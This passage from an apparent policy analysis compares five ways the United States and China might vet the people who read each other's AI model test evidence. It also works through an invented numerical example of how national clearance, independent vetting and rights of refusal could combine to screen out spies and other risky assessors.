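The United States and China could choose among at least five ways of deciding who reads the evidence. Most of the concessions fall about equally on both governments, but a few fall more heavily on one.

| Arrangement | The United States would have to accept | China would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance by the nominating state alone | Chinese assessors whom only Beijing had investigated | American assessors whom only Washington had investigated |
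| Vetting by the body alone | Readers chosen without police or intelligence files | The same, and foreign investigators asking questions in China |
| Each side's own inspectors | Chinese officials reading tests of the most advanced American models | American officials inside laboratories that depend on scarce chips |
| Neutral-country nationals only | Findings on Chinese models that no American had checked | Findings on American models that no Chinese expert had checked |
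| Layered form | Chinese career staff, a cap on refusals and an exemption from export law | Chinese staff whom Beijing could not recall, a cap on refusals and an exemption from secrecy law |

#### Clearance by the nominating state alone

National clearance would be quick to set up, because both countries already investigate their own officials, and it would let each country keep its vetting files at home. Critics would object that a Chinese clearance shows only that China trusts the assessor. Even NATO lets an outsider read secrets only if the host would share similar secrets with the outsider's government, under paragraph 49 of its security directive.

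Supporters of national clearance could respond by holding each government responsible for leaks by the assessors it clears. If a file leaked through a Chinese assessor, China would lose its right to nominate assessors for five years, whatever the assessor's motive. Beijing would then have a reason to screen out careless people and to hesitate before asking an honest assessor for a file. The United States would face the same penalty.

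The guarantee depends on tracing leaks. If a full transcript appeared online, investigators could start with the list of people who had opened it. But if an assessor described a jailbreak from memory to an engineer in Beijing, the developer might never find out. A government could also plant evidence to make a rival's nominee look guilty. The penalty would therefore require a neutral investigator, who would have to see the access logs and perhaps the leaked file.

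#### Vetting by the body alone

Neither the United States nor China would control independent vetting, so the vetting body could ask whether candidates had worked for their own country's intelligence service, which national investigators have no reason to hold against them. In return, each government would let an organization without police files decide who could read its companies' test results. Its citizens who applied would also have to disclose their debts and relationships to an office where the rival's nationals might work.

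The Cherkasov case is a strong argument against relying on this method. Supporters can reasonably point out that the body does not have to catch every spy before hiring them, because probation and monitoring would make planting an agent slower and more expensive.

But if the FBI knew that a candidate was a Chinese intelligence officer and the body relied only on its own checks, American officials could warn it but could not stop the appointment. No American administration is likely to accept that, and China would want the same protection against American candidates. The obvious remedy is to give each government a right of refusal, which would turn independent vetting into a version of the layered arrangement.

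#### Each side's own inspectors

Under mutual inspection, American and Chinese officials would each read the evidence on the other country's models. Each government would trust its own readers and would not need to vet anyone else's. This fits the current politics better than an international staff does. When Trump announced the joint guardrails, he said they would be made by "the two of us", and he might see a permanent body with its own employees as the kind of regulation he opposes. Most two-country arms treaties have also relied on mutual inspection.

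However, these inspectors would have a duty to tell their own government what they read, which would be far more than INF inspectors learned from the outside of a missile. If Bessent is right that American laboratories lead, China would also learn more from American files than the United States would from Chinese ones. China would worry that American inspectors in its data centres could see which chips it used and perhaps work out who had supplied them, information that would help the Commerce Department enforce its export controls.

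The best defence of this arrangement is that everyone knows what has been disclosed. A developer can fix the jailbreaks a file describes before a named inspector reads it on a known date, whereas it would not know to repair anything if a spy had copied the file. Each government can also begin by sharing evidence that would teach the other little.

Mutual inspection also leaves nobody to settle a disagreement. Under the 2025 draft, both sides must approve a training run, so a deadlock prevents the run from starting. That works for permission given in advance, but it would work badly if American inspectors found that a model already on sale had crossed a limit and Chinese inspectors denied it. Other states could not judge who was right without seeing the evidence.

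#### Assessors from neutral countries

A body could bar Americans and Chinese from reading each other's evidence and employ only people from countries outside the rivalry. Neither government would then need to worry that a rival's official was memorizing its companies' secrets, but both would have to act on findings that none of their own experts had checked.

Finding enough neutral experts would be difficult, since most of the institutes in the international testing network belong to the United States or its allies. Beijing might accept people from Singapore or Kenya, but two or three countries could not supply experts in every field needed. Many candidates from elsewhere would have studied in the United States or worked for an American company. American and Chinese intelligence services would both try to recruit the few who qualified, and a small country's security service might not notice.

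Supporters can argue more narrowly that an assessor does not need to be neutral about everything, as long as her government has little use for the particular file she reads. Washington and Beijing could also each test her work without seeing the file, by sending written questions about her finding. Two assessors could mark the same answers separately.

The claim holds best for unfixed weaknesses in particular models, but it does not hold for biological evidence, from which a country without biological expertise could learn something new.

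#### A layered arrangement

The body could combine several of these methods so that each covered some of the others' gaps:

1. The nominating state certifies the candidate's identity and confirms that its files show no serious crime, terrorist link or blackmail risk. Other countries where she has lived are asked to do the same.
2. The body interviews her, checks her career and asks about any work for an intelligence service, including her own country's.
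3. Once a year, each evidence-holding state reviews the list. It can refuse up to a quarter of the candidates in each specialism without giving reasons.
4. The body employs the people who remain on long contracts, and their governments cannot recall them.

Each government would give up something it values. Washington would have to accept that some Chinese nationals would pass vetting and that Congress would need to exempt them from export rules. Beijing would lose control over Chinese scientists who might spend ten years abroad and reach conclusions it disliked. Each government would also have to accept that the other might refuse some of its best people.

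The most serious objection is that a careful government could get an agent through all four steps, because he would have a clean record and a genuine career, and the rival might know nothing about him. An honest employee could also come under pressure later. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and a contract with an international body would not release anyone from that duty. UN contracts helped UNMOVIC's reputation in Iraq, but nobody has shown that they reduced leaks.

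The steps fail in different ways. A government will screen out its own criminals but not its own agents. A rival has no interest in protecting those agents and may know who they are. The body could also reduce the pressure on honest staff by offering their close families a home in the host country, although the nominating state would have to let them leave. Requiring two people to open each file together would make copying harder, but both would still remember what they read.

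### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the steps might combine. Suppose one state nominates 1,000 of its nationals to read evidence held by its rival. Of these, 50 are ordinary risks who might sell a file or give in to blackmail, 100 secretly work for their own state, and 850 are trustworthy. Assume that vetting never removes a trustworthy person.

National clearance removes 30 of the 50 ordinary risks and none of the state's agents, because the state does not want to remove them. Of the 970 people left, 120 (12.4 percent) are risky.

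The body has weaker information about crime and debt, so on its own it removes only 10 of the ordinary risks. It also catches five agents. That leaves 985 people, of whom 135 (13.7 percent) are risky.

If the body checks people who have already passed national clearance, it again catches 20 percent of the ordinary risks (four of the remaining 20) and 5 percent of the agents (five of 100). That leaves 961 people, of whom 111 are risky.

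The rival then refuses 200 of the 961, within the limit of a quarter. In the good case, it refuses 60 of the 95 remaining agents, whom its intelligence service has identified, and 140 trustworthy people. In the bad case, it refuses 200 people at random.

| Procedure | People left | Ordinary risks | State agents | Share who are risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 15.0% |
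| National clearance alone | 970 | 20 | 100 | 12.4% |
| The body alone | 985 | 40 | 95 | 13.7% |
| National clearance, then the body | 961 | 16 | 95 | 11.6% |
| Both, then 200 informed refusals | 761 | 16 | 35 | 6.7% |
| Both, then 200 random refusals | 761 | about 13 | about 75 | 11.6% |

Informed refusals lower the percentage of agents more than both rounds of vetting together. To reach 6.7 percent without them, the body would have to catch 55 of the 100 agents instead of five, which seems far beyond an organization without intelligence sources. Random refusals leave the percentage unchanged, and the body loses 200 experts, about 177 of them trustworthy. A government acting out of spite could do more damage than that by refusing the best experts.

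These results depend on the assumed detection rates. If the rival's intelligence service identified only 30 agents, its 200 refusals would leave 10.6 percent risky, a small gain for the loss of 170 trustworthy experts.

The number of agents matters just as much. If only 10 of the 1,000 nominees worked for their state and the detection rates stayed the same, both rounds of vetting would leave about 2.6 percent risky. Another 200 refusals would lower that only to about 2.5 percent, while excluding around 194 trustworthy people. A right of refusal is therefore worthwhile only if the other side is sending many agents. Neither government can know this for certain, and each may well assume that the other is.

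The percentages also give equal weight to all risky people. For a pathogen protocol, the ordinary risks could be the greater danger, and national clearance removes most of them. For a transcript that would help train a rival's model, the state's agents are the greater danger, and only the refusals remove many of them.

Even with the best result, if the body hired 60 assessors at random from the final 761, it could expect about four to be risky, including about three working for their own state. The body would have to write its access rules assuming that some of its staff were reporting home.

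### What they might accept first

Of the five arrangements, the layered one offers both governments the most protection relative to what they would give up, but it needs the most trust to set up. It requires a new organization, a budget and changes to the law in two countries that have not yet put their understanding on military AI in writing. If Trump and Xi decided to check each other's models in the next year or so, they would more likely send their own inspectors, because they could do that without creating anything new.

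The United States and China could limit the damage from a leak by starting with biological tests, since each already has experts who would learn little from the other's files. Each side could propose a short list of scientists and let the other strike out names, as the INF Treaty allowed for inspectors. The first file could come from an older model its developer has already withdrawn, without the marking scheme. This would test whether the two governments could agree on names and visas before either shared anything valuable.

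Assessment of evidence about weaknesses in current models should wait until there is a permanent staff. This evidence would help a rival most, and neither government would accept the other's inspectors. A few career staff from third countries could read it first, under rules that both governments had already tried out on biological evidence. China and the United States would still want to be able to refuse individuals, but they would have less to fear from each candidate.

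The order matters because an early leak could end the effort. If a Chinese inspector took home a jailbreak for an American model in the first month, Washington would probably stop the exchange and might bring back a licence requirement like the one it imposed in June. A leak from an old biological file would do less harm, and the two governments would have more time to find out how it happened.
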